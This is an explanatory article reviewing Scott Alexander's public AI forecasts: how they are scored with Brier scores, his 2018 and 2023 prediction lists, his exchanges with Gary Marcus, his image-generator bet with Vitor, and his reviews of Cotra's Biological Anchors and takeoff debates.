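# Scott Alexander's AI forecasting record

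## How forecasts are scored, and what Alexander's early essays and prediction lists said about AI

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who has made public forecasts about artificial intelligence for more than a decade, first on the blog Slate Star Codex and now on its successor, Astral Codex Ten. He is not an AI researcher. People read his forecasts partly because the blogs have a large and argumentative audience, and partly because he gives probabilities and later scores his predictions. Slate Star Codex's *Five More Years* (2018), a list of predictions for 2023, drew 597 comments. Lists of this kind are the easiest of his forecasts to check. He has also made a bet with a reader about image generators, estimated when AI will match human workers, and written AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, with co-authors.

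Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Alexander has used in more than one sense. In 2023 he explained it as human-level AI, and in the same year he wrote that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". Both remarks appear in *GPT-4*, an entry in a machine-made archive of Astral Codex Ten. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The term has that meaning below unless an older source uses it differently. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Alexander now gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034, so his median is 2034.

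### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong, so scorers look at many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance will happen. If 90% of them happen, the forecaster was underconfident, and if only half do, the forecaster was overconfident.

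The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each event 70% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the other three scores 0.01, because her forecasts distinguished the events that happened from those that did not. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so that score is a natural baseline.

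The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

Forecasts of exactly 50% are hard to score for calibration. A 50% chance of rain is also a 50% chance of no rain, so the share of such forecasts that come true depends on how the forecaster worded them. In a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander noted that his readers argue about this every year.

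A larger difficulty is the small number of forecasts. If a forecaster's 70% forecasts each have a 70% chance of coming true, the share that comes true among *n* independent ones will typically differ from 70% by the square root of 0.21/*n*. That is 26 percentage points for three forecasts, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84 forecasts, all at 70%. Nobody has that many AI forecasts from Alexander, and several of those he has made depend on the same technology, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

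A good result on a short list can also be luck. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI experts about future milestones in a survey that Alexander has often had to address. According to his 2022 summary, in the archive entry *DeepMind*, the experts' median date for AI that could "outperform humans at all tasks" was 2062, though the answers shifted a good deal with the wording of the question. Others later scored the survey's forecasts for nearer milestones. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one commenter pointed out that a newer panel of experts had predicted several milestones would take five years, but ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter concluded that the 2016 panel had probably done well by coincidence.

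### The yearly lists and the contests

Alexander scored a list of predictions for every year from 2014 to 2021. He published each list, with a probability for every statement, near the start of the year, except in 2021, when he was late and published it in April. After the year ended, he marked the results himself, putting true statements in bold and false ones in italics, and leaving ambiguous ones in plain type.

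The lists cover a wide range of subjects. The 2021 list opens with politics and world events. Alexander gave an 80% chance that Joe Biden's approval rating would be above 50%, 70% that the Tokyo Olympics would take place on schedule, and 20% that the war between Russia and Ukraine would flare up in a major way. Later items cover his friends' jobs, health and housing. According to the archive entry *MIRI*, the same part of the list has three forecasts about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that was then thinking of leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. Alexander gave 20% to a move to Washington State, 20% to New England and 20% to anywhere else. These forecasts are about an office's location and give no information about the speed of AI progress. They also show why counting items can mislead, since at most one of the three could come true.

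By 2018 Alexander had become dissatisfied with twelve-month prediction lists. He wrote that not much changes in a year and that most of what does change is hard to put into a scorable statement. This is a considerable limitation for AI, because a forecaster can use such a list to predict whether one program will win one game, but hardly to predict where the technology is going.

Alexander's 2021 list still consisted of his own probabilities, but for 2022 he turned the exercise into a public contest. With Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, whom he calls amateur statisticians, he collected probabilities from 508 people on 71 yes-or-no questions, including whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow would end the year above 35,000. The most accurate entrant was a data scientist in Amazon's forecasting division, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023).

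A contest like this measures something a little different from a personal list. Under the Brier score, honest probabilities are the best strategy only for someone who wants the best expected score, and someone who wants to win may do better by exaggerating. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, exaggerated and admitted it in the pseudonym he entered under. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* reports that he accepted a slightly worse expected score for a better chance of doing very well.

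### The 2018 forecasts for 2023

Alexander's five-year list from February 2018 has seven numbered items on AI, which makes it a better test than his yearly lists. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), a post on a personal blog, compares its writer's own 2018 probabilities with Alexander's for the same items. The outcomes below come from outside evidence, not Alexander's 2023 grading.

| Forecast for February 2023 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor | Outcome |
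|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can hail a driverless car in one or more US cities | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| The same in at least five of the ten largest US cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Self-driving trucks have replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
| AI beats a top human player at StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes |
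| MIRI still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes |
| AI risk as a field feels more / equally / less widely accepted | 50% / 40% / 10% | 60% / 30% / 10% | Probably more |

*Self-driving car bets* (2023) is by a forecaster who lost money on a 2016 bet, made at even odds, that self-driving ride services would operate in ten American cities by July 2023. The first service that might have counted opened in Phoenix in 2022, and in mid-2023 ten cities still looked at least a couple of years away. The Phoenix service is enough to satisfy Alexander's 80% item but far too little for his 30% one. Bayesian Investor concedes having done "much worse than Scott" on self-driving trucks and on self-driving cars that a private buyer could own.

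The StarCraft item came true before the end of 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a leading professional, by five games to none on 19 December 2018, according to the DeepMind account quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. Many observers complained that the match was unfair because AlphaStar controlled the game with more speed and precision than any human could. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) thought this mostly correct, though he found the comparison harder to make than it looks. The complaint affects the significance of the win, but the item still came true because Alexander's wording required only a win.

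The last row is harder to score objectively because Alexander asked how the field would "subjectively" feel, which leaves him as the judge. By early 2022 he was saying that AI safety had grown from the hobbyhorse of a few transhumanists into a "medium-sized respectable field", which strongly suggests he thought it had become more accepted.

On the six yes-or-no items, Alexander's Brier score is 0.06, against 0.17 for Bayesian Investor. All six turned out the way he thought more likely. His probabilities implied that three of the events would happen, and three did. This is limited evidence, though. If his probabilities were exactly right and the items independent, he had only about a one-in-five chance of favoring the correct side on all six, so the result is compatible with good calibration and also with some underconfidence. His probabilities are also coarse. He explained in the comments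 that he had put Donald Trump's chance of re-election at about 25% and rounded it to 20% to fit his bins.

None of the items fell on the wrong side of 50%, so there is no outright miss to classify. Alexander's errors were small: he expected somewhat too much of self-driving cars and somewhat too little of game-playing AI. More tellingly, many others expected more from cars than he did. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, even Brooks (2023) decided after five years that some of his own dated predictions had been too optimistic, though he had made them to cool the excitement over robots and self-driving cars.

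Alexander's choice of questions helped his score, because his list had no scored item on language models or image generators, and a Brier score covers only the questions on the list. He mentioned both only in prose, writing that if AI generated images or even stories to a prompt, everyone would agree that this was totally different from real art or storytelling. By 2021 he was telling readers that OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and generate pictures. He seems to have known that his list might leave out something important, since he gave 80% to the statement that he would totally miss the most important trend of the five years.

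Other parts of the prose held up well. Alexander predicted that there would be no "Truckpocalypse", and that mass unemployment from technology would remain an academic matter, with no obvious large-scale sign of it. Bayesian Investor had expected a recession that about half of commentators would blame on technology, and admits being very wrong about the causes of unemployment in 2020. Alexander's claim that nothing before 2023 would lead anyone to take AI's achievements more seriously was too strong. He underestimated how much would change, and his own later remark about GPT-4 counts against the claim.

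His forecasts on other subjects went less well. Bayesian Investor, whose overall verdict was that Alexander had done a bit better, called his record on American politics "crappy". One item shows how heavily the Brier score punishes false certainty. Alexander gave 1% to a substantial overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. That single forecast has a squared gap of 0.98, while the six AI items together come to 0.36. (Bayesian Investor also said 1%.)

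Scores also depend on who does the grading, since two honest graders could give opposite marks to the same forecast, even one that looks plain. In the online discussion of *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, which calvinfo posted, a reader accused another self-grading forecaster of "rules lawyering" for saying that Waymo and Zoox robotaxis did not count as self-driving because a human operator steps in a small fraction of the time. Alexander's 80% item would have failed on that strict reading.

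### From scaling to the forecasts for 2028

The 2018 list has no date for human-level AI. Alexander gave a rough one in 2021, when a reader asked for a convincing argument that AGI was possible within about fifty years. His first answer was to measure how capable computers had become over the decades and extend the line to the human level, which usually gives a date around the middle of the century. He admitted that this would convince few people, since "capable" is so hard to define.

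He then fell back on what he called the stupidest possible prior, 50–50. He would not give those odds to faster-than-light travel by 2100, which looks physically impossible, or to good slower-than-light starships, which hardly anyone is working on. AI, by contrast, was advancing quickly, with billions of dollars behind it. Trend lines, expert opinion and prediction markets all gave him reasons to go higher, so he would not go below 50–50. This forecast is cautious, and its date is so far off that it is nearly impossible to score.

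It rested on a more definite belief about how AGI would come. Alexander argued that human brains closely resemble rat brains and differ mainly in being much bigger, which suggests that a basic working brain becomes intelligent when it grows. He thought AI was following the same course through scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). AI builders had taken what he called a "blob of learning-ability" and trained it on text, pictures or games, using huge amounts of data. He therefore considered the path to AGI "pretty straight", but added that lots of smart people disagreed.

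Two years later he was less sure about what would come next. When he graded the 2018 list in February 2023, he also made forecasts for 2028. He wrote that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, might in theory run into limits, such as using up all the text ever written. Cost could also slow progress. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, and thought that after another hundredfold increase even large companies would be betting their existence on a single model. He still expected scaling to bring gains, but with possible "hiccups that slow things down a little".

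The forecasts themselves fit that mood. These are the AI items that Bayesian Investor quotes and answers:

| Forecast for 2028 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor |
|---|---|---|
| AI directly causes a visible bump or dip in a big economic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20%, depending on the reading |
| Leading big tech company is ahead of / level with / behind the leading AI-only company in AI products | 25% / 50% / 25% | 20% / 50% / 30% |
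| The critic Gary Marcus can still find three fairly normal situations where the best language AIs make ridiculous errors | 30% | 25% |
| AI reaches mediocre human level at any computer game after unlimited practice against itself | 25% | 35% true, 25% false, 40% unresolvable |
| AI learns a new computer game about as fast as a human beginner | 10% | 30% true, 25% false, 45% unresolvable |
| A useful product delivers on the idea of AI with a scratchpad or stable memory | 50% | Too vague |
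| AI makes a short cartoon clip roughly to order | 40% | 75% |
| AI makes a movie to order that equals big-budget films | 2% | 6% |
| AI deepfake pornography to order is technically possible / available to the average person | 70% / 30% | 85% / 25% |
| AI writes a philosophy paper good enough for a journal | 65% | 70% |
| AI writes poetry that Alexander cannot tell from his favourite poets' | 70% | 80% |
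| AI drug design notably raises new drug applications | 20% | 15% |
| Something at least as exciting elsewhere in scientific research | 30% | 30% |
| 350,000 Americans talk at least monthly to an AI advertised as a therapist or coach | 5% | 6% |
| 350,000 Americans talk at least weekly to an AI romantic companion | 33% | 40% |
| People worried about offensive AI treat those worried about extinction as allies / enemies / it's complicated | 25% / 35% / 40% | 20% / 30% / 50% |
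| AI is a bigger / equal / smaller political issue than abortion | 20% / 20% / 60% | 55% / 25% / 20% |

The film items already show a gap between Alexander's expectations and what happened. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a hobbyist describes making a full-length film with the AI models Fable and Sol in charge and video generators supplying the footage. At the current price of one generator, Gemini Omni Flash, the finished film would cost $645.40. Including the discarded footage, which was about seven times as long as the film, would bring the total to $5,146.10. Omni Flash produces clips of 4 to 12 seconds from a description, which satisfies the cartoon-clip item more than a year before its deadline. Alexander's 40% forecast for that item therefore leaned toward underestimating progress, and his rival's 75% was better.

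His 2% forecast for a big-budget equivalent is still unresolved. The same hobbyist calls video generators "still pretty bad" and complains that Omni Flash cannot extend its own clips. Alexander also has a question on Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. It requires a film "more or less comparable" to a studio production, a somewhat easier standard than the one in his list. A stored copy of the question, *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full…*, shows traders at 26%, far above his 2% even after some allowance for the wording.

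The scratchpad item looks met too. Companies now sell models that write out their working before they answer, though a strict grader could object that these don't meet Alexander's phrase "fulfills the promise". On the Gary Marcus question, traders were more sceptical of AI than Alexander had been. An older copy of Manifold's market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to…* showed a 43% chance, against his 30%. A yes requires three questions that any average teenager could answer and that a leading chatbot gets wrong at least half the time, with no hacking-like tricks.

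The rest are due for grading in 2028, and much of the grading will be subjective. Only Alexander can say whether a poem fools him or what counts as equally exciting science. The comparison between big tech and AI-only companies is flawed for a different reason. Alexander listed DeepMind as an AI-only company, although Google owns it. Bayesian Investor thought DeepMind was the most likely to have the best technology, but could not tell whether its work would end up in Google's products. The two forecasters disagree most about politics, where Alexander gave a 60% chance that AI would matter less than abortion and Bayesian Investor gave 20%.

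## Language and image models: the dispute with Gary Marcus and the bet with Vitor

Alexander began writing at length about language models in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user types. GPT-2 had learned only to predict the next word, and Alexander was interested in the idea that the human brain also runs largely on prediction. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* points out that people fill in the end of a familiar sentence before consciously thinking about it. He admitted that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain does nothing but predict. (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude* quotes him as saying that the best AI of 2019 was about as good as a brain running at 5% capacity.

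A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 merely blended up the internet and served the result. Alexander replied that people do the same (SSC Podcast, 2019). His example was plagiarism, which ranges gradually from copying a sentence to rewriting all of it. If he was right, a model that kept getting better at prediction would eventually appear to think, though the argument doesn't establish when.

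Alexander was more guarded about GPT-3, the much larger model of 2020. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) opens by warning that he is no expert and is mostly summarising other people's questions. His boldest claim from that time about how fast AI would progress was in a comment under the post, which a reader called Vitor held against him two years later. According to Vitor, Alexander had said that GPT-like models would have about 100 trillion parameters by mid-2022. Alexander put GPT-3 at roughly 100 billion, a thousandth of that number, and the newest OpenAI language model he could test in June 2022 was still an improved GPT-3.

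If Vitor reported the comment correctly, Alexander badly overestimated how fast parameter counts would grow. Alexander seems never to have disputed Vitor's account. He cut the sentence describing the comment when he first quoted Vitor's challenge, in June 2022, but printed it in full that September and again in 2025. In his defence, parameters are only a means to an end, and a forecaster can be wrong about their number but right about what models will soon do.

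### The exchange with Marcus

In 2022 Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, but it muddled his descriptions. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven. DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and wrote that he expected them "to go away with a few months of future research". Vitor thought the failures showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly fixing them would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

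Alexander gave his reasons in *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 7 June 2022. He based them on the record of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who collects language models' errors, often with Ernest Davis. Marcus had concluded from GPT-2's errors that it was time to consider other approaches to AI. Alexander reran the failed prompts on the newest version of GPT-3.

One prompt described two trophies on a table, said that another was added, and left the model to give the total. GPT-2 had answered five, and the newer model answered three. Another prompt described someone with a bad cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had written that the drinker then died, while the newer model wrote that the drinker took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste.

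The newer model correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for an answer in which a lawyer with stained trousers still went to court in a bathing suit, though the model now added that this was not normal court attire. Alexander concluded that the next model would fix the errors in a year or two. He expected OpenAI to release a DALL-E 3 "in a year or two", much bigger but otherwise basically the same, that would solve all the problems he had found.

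In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that many of the examples no longer worked but denied that this mattered much, because all the kinds of error he and Davis had listed, such as those in physical and social reasoning, remained. He also reported a flaw that Davis had found in the test. Alexander had retried only the prompts that the old models got wrong, so he could not see whether the newer ones had got worse on the others. This objection is serious because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so even a model with no new ability will seem to improve on a list of its own past failures. When Davis compared the versions on the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller gain and some answers that had got worse.

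The next generation of models made the objection less important. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post correctly. A commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these well-known questions. The tester had reworded a couple of them and got equally good answers, which is weak evidence against this.

Marcus had offered a bet of his own that he and Davis, given free access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander refused because he expected them to succeed. The two men agreed that the next model would be better and still make mistakes, but disagreed about whether scaling up the same kind of model would eventually fix them.

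Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that a large enough language model might reason well. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, which he called the "irresponsible answer" because nobody knows how to make the comparison. By those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how Marcus concluded from this that a brain-sized model would fail.

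Marcus's answer was that the models lack a skill, world-modelling, that no amount of text will supply. Alexander doubted that it is a separate skill. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world-model or not. He thought that people build logical reasoning slowly out of pattern-matching, and that a large enough network might do the same. But he was "close to 50-50" on this, far less certain than his tone on DALL-E would suggest. He then put numbers on five statements, and Marcus answered each of them in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*

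| Statement | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | Basically agrees |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Too vague |
| The first AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | "Descendant" is too loose |
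| It also does so without a shift to the symbol-handling systems that Marcus favours | 66% | 20% |
| It needs no further paradigm shift at all, beyond such things as sensors and a longer memory for text | 40% | 10% |

GPT-4's fifteen correct answers suggest that the second statement came true years early, at least by the test of the ten-year-old. The last three can't be graded until AGI exists, and they may be hard to grade even then. Marcus said that a system should count as a paradigm shift if it uses a language model as one component alongside a memory of discrete facts that it can read and write. Alexander might well call the same system a language model with an attachment. Marcus accepted the last two as bets, but he and Alexander seem never to have agreed on terms. According to Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Alexander noted Marcus's probabilities, said that Marcus had tweeted about him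 23 times in six days, and announced that he would stop.

### The bet and its gradings

Alexander and Vitor agreed to give five prompts to the best image generator available on 1 June 2025, which Alexander could choose, and to make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular" for three of the five prompts. The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. Alexander gave no probability, so the bet can't be used to measure his calibration, but staking equal sums implies that he thought he had a better than even chance.

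The table shows how each prompt fared. Alexander graded the images from DALL-E 2, Google's first Imagen, Imagen 3 and GPT-4o. Evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI graded the images from DALL-E 3 and the first Imagen, so the first Imagen has two sets of grades.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept 2022: Alexander / Surge | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
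|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No / No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes / Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Yes / No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No / No | No | No | Yes |
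| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | No | Yes / No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 / 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had run the prompts for him on Imagen. The model would not draw people, so he replaced every human with a robot, and he accepted the last picture even though its robot did not look much like a farmer. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he reasoned that AI had probably reached this level before he made the bet. He took the result as a sign that AI was moving faster than expected, and it made him more confident that scale and ordinary progress could solve very hard problems.

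His readers objected, and Surge AI asked ten of its evaluators to grade the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The evaluators split five to five on the llama because some thought the supposed bell looked like a globe. None of them saw a farmer. The company also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. Nobody guessed that the llama had a bell on its tail or that the fox was wearing lipstick. This is a good check on wishful grading, because people who know what a picture should contain tend to find it there.

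In another of Surge's tests, twenty evaluators compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, the model that had scored zero. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Most of the three months' progress that Alexander had announced was therefore in the grading. He withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. (Surge gives the stake as $3,000 and does not explain the figure. Alexander's terms say $100, and that is what he asked Vitor for in the end.)

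Vitor complained separately, in the comments on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, that Alexander had announced the result without asking him, and that when Alexander retracted it he apologised to several well-known people but not to Vitor. Alexander also wrote in 2025 that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for humans, but Vitor denied ever agreeing to this.

Later progress was slower than Alexander had expected. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), five evaluators rated ten images per prompt from each of the two newer generators. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat images and two of its ten farmer images passed, but none of its images for the other three prompts did. None of Midjourney's fifty images passed. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

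By Alexander's count, Imagen 3 got three of the five prompts right in December 2024, enough to win the bet. Someone else who ran the prompts on it counted four. Alexander could not get Chen to confirm a pass, so he let the bet run its full length. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try. Gwern accepted the result, conceding that the ball was red after correction for the picture's yellow tint.

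Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* wrongly dates GPT-4o to May 2025. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and added its image generator in March 2025, so the first clear pass came about 33 months into the 36-month bet. Vitor later admitted being too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and pointed out that Alexander would have lost a two-year bet.

### A right bet and a wrong schedule

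Alexander won the three-year bet fairly, but his other judgments about the same problem made progress look faster than it was. His earlier remark that such flaws would disappear within a few months was wrong by about two and a half years. OpenAI released a DALL-E 3 within the year or two he had allowed, but it solved two of his five prompts instead of all of them. In his one attempt to grade the question early, he overstated what the model could do.

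Other forecasters made the same error as Alexander, though many of them probably knew that he had already claimed a win. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. The 85 forecasters there put the chance at 90%, but the answer was no. Alexander reports that prediction markets put it at 62%. Chen's verdict upset some of the traders, one of whom called him an asshole. The squared error was 0.81 for the Metaculus forecast and 0.38 for the markets' figure, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

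The stricter graders seem to have been right. Alexander later agreed, writing in 2025 that the older models had been "blundering about" and getting some prompts right by coincidence. The bet's terms made it easier to win by luck, since three good pictures out of fifty could be enough, but GPT-4o's success did not depend on this.

It is less clear that the win supports his view of scaling. He had predicted that a bigger but otherwise similar model would succeed. Several readers on Astral Codex Ten thought GPT-4o had improved because OpenAI built image generation into the language model itself, whereas older systems had passed a written prompt to a separate generator. If they are right, much of the improvement came from a change of design. That would still fit his original guess that DALL-E needed a better language model. The bet was only about whether AI would draw the pictures, so its result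 doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Marcus's objection to the win

Marcus congratulated Alexander and said he had won a "stupid bet". In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus argued that success on five prompts is a modest result, and that Alexander had used it to suggest that AI had mastered compositionality, a much larger claim. Alexander's wording gave some basis for this criticism. In 2022 he had been careful not to claim that Imagen had fully mastered the skill, but the first sentence of his 2025 post describes the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality".

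Marcus also worried that the results might be contaminated, because the prompts had been public for three years and a company could have trained its model on them or on similar pictures. Alexander told his readers that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. Marcus's own tests support this claim. In one, GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee, a scene nobody was likely to have trained it to draw.

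GPT-4o did worse with more complicated scenes. Marcus asked it for five characters on a stage, in order: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. The pictures were wrong whatever the cause, but some of the errors may come from something other than misreading the sentence. Readers of Alexander's blog had noticed that image generators tend to revert to what is usual in pictures, so that clocks often show ten past ten whatever time the user asks for. The same tendency makes it hard to get a dog with five legs.

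Alexander had already conceded much of this in the post Marcus was attacking. He had asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a headline about him winning the bet. The fox was supposed to have a red basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get the picture quite right, and one reader noticed that the raven was sitting on a shoulder that was not the fox's.

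He explained this by comparing the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that it is hard to square with the fact that the model can access the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once AI could plan a picture, draw part of it, check it against the prompt and continue, but this time he gave no date.

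Vitor took a position between the two men. Vitor thought the five prompts had been a bit too easy, but that compositionality was still one of the main weaknesses of current AI, in text as well as pictures. Vitor gave the example of a request for the language model Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude described its changes clearly, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and did not run.

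Marcus proposed a new bet and predicted that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander gave a 30% chance that in early 2028 Marcus will still be able to catch the best language models in ridiculous errors.

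## Alexander on when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be

Alexander's forecasts of human-level AI are harder to grade than his bet with Vitor, because most of the dates are still years away. They also rely less on his own tests of AI systems and more on other people's models. He has returned most often to the model in Biological Anchors, a report Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Cotra gave "transformative AI", roughly AI that can do everything as well as humans, a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

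### Cotra's model

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such an AI with how much a developer could afford in each future year. Her forecast is the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

Nobody knows how much computation human-level AI would need, so Cotra took reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The central one is the human brain. She assumed that a program as capable as a brain would perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and that training it would take something like 10³³ operations. The training figure depends on how long the AI's tasks last, because an AI learning to plan over weeks needs far more computation per training example than one learning from tasks that last seconds. So Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks. Another anchor was the computation done by the brains of all animals during evolution, most of it in nematode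 worms.

She then weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. The middle of the combined estimate was about 10³⁵ operations, with enormous uncertainty on both sides. OpenAI had used about 10²³ to train GPT-3, or about a trillionth as many.

Developers can close the gap by spending more, buying chips that do more operations per dollar, and finding algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying these gains together gives the growth in effective compute. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

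### Alexander's 2022 review

Alexander reviewed the report in February 2022 together with a rebuttal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who expected AI much sooner. Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Eliezer* reproduces much of their argument. Yudkowsky began with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the growth of processing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached Moravec's 2010 level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought comparing brains and computers this way was unsound because they use computation too differently. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts.

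His other main argument was that researchers would probably find a better approach than deep learning long before 2052. Alexander found these two arguments the most persuasive, but thought they mostly made Cotra's date more uncertain and did little to show that it was too late. A new approach might need more computation than deep learning, or deep learning might fail and the next idea might take decades to arrive. In Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Bio Anchors*, Alexander calls this "a pretty strong response", since Moravec and others had expected AI too soon.

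Yudkowsky also brought up Platt's Law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Alexander had taken the similar dates from surveys and forecasting sites as support for her estimate, and now had to consider that they might all share the same bias. He looked at an analysis of past forecasts and was "split on what to think".

The following year, Alexander called Cotra's answers to such objections convincing and endorsed a range of dates with hers near the middle, which is the best evidence of how far she persuaded him. He had treated Yudkowsky's objection as a reason for wider error bars. Opinion has since moved toward earlier dates, as Yudkowsky expected, so Alexander gave too little weight to the possibility that Cotra's date was too late.

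### Davidson and the speed of takeoff

In April 2022 Alexander reviewed a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development and passes human ability. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a gradual takeoff in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Yudkowsky expected a sudden one, and compared it to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI companies will work on any skill that makes their product more useful. According to Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Ajeya*, Christiano convinced Alexander not to put much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. Alexander also complained that both men kept trading analogies, which can support any conclusion.

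Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, replaced the analogies with numbers in 2023. He extended her model to include AI that helps with AI research. In one example, he supposed that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that discoveries get harder, and that by the time AGI exists a doubling will require a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer with enough computers to train an AGI could run about 100 million copies of it. Those copies would do that much work in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed a month.

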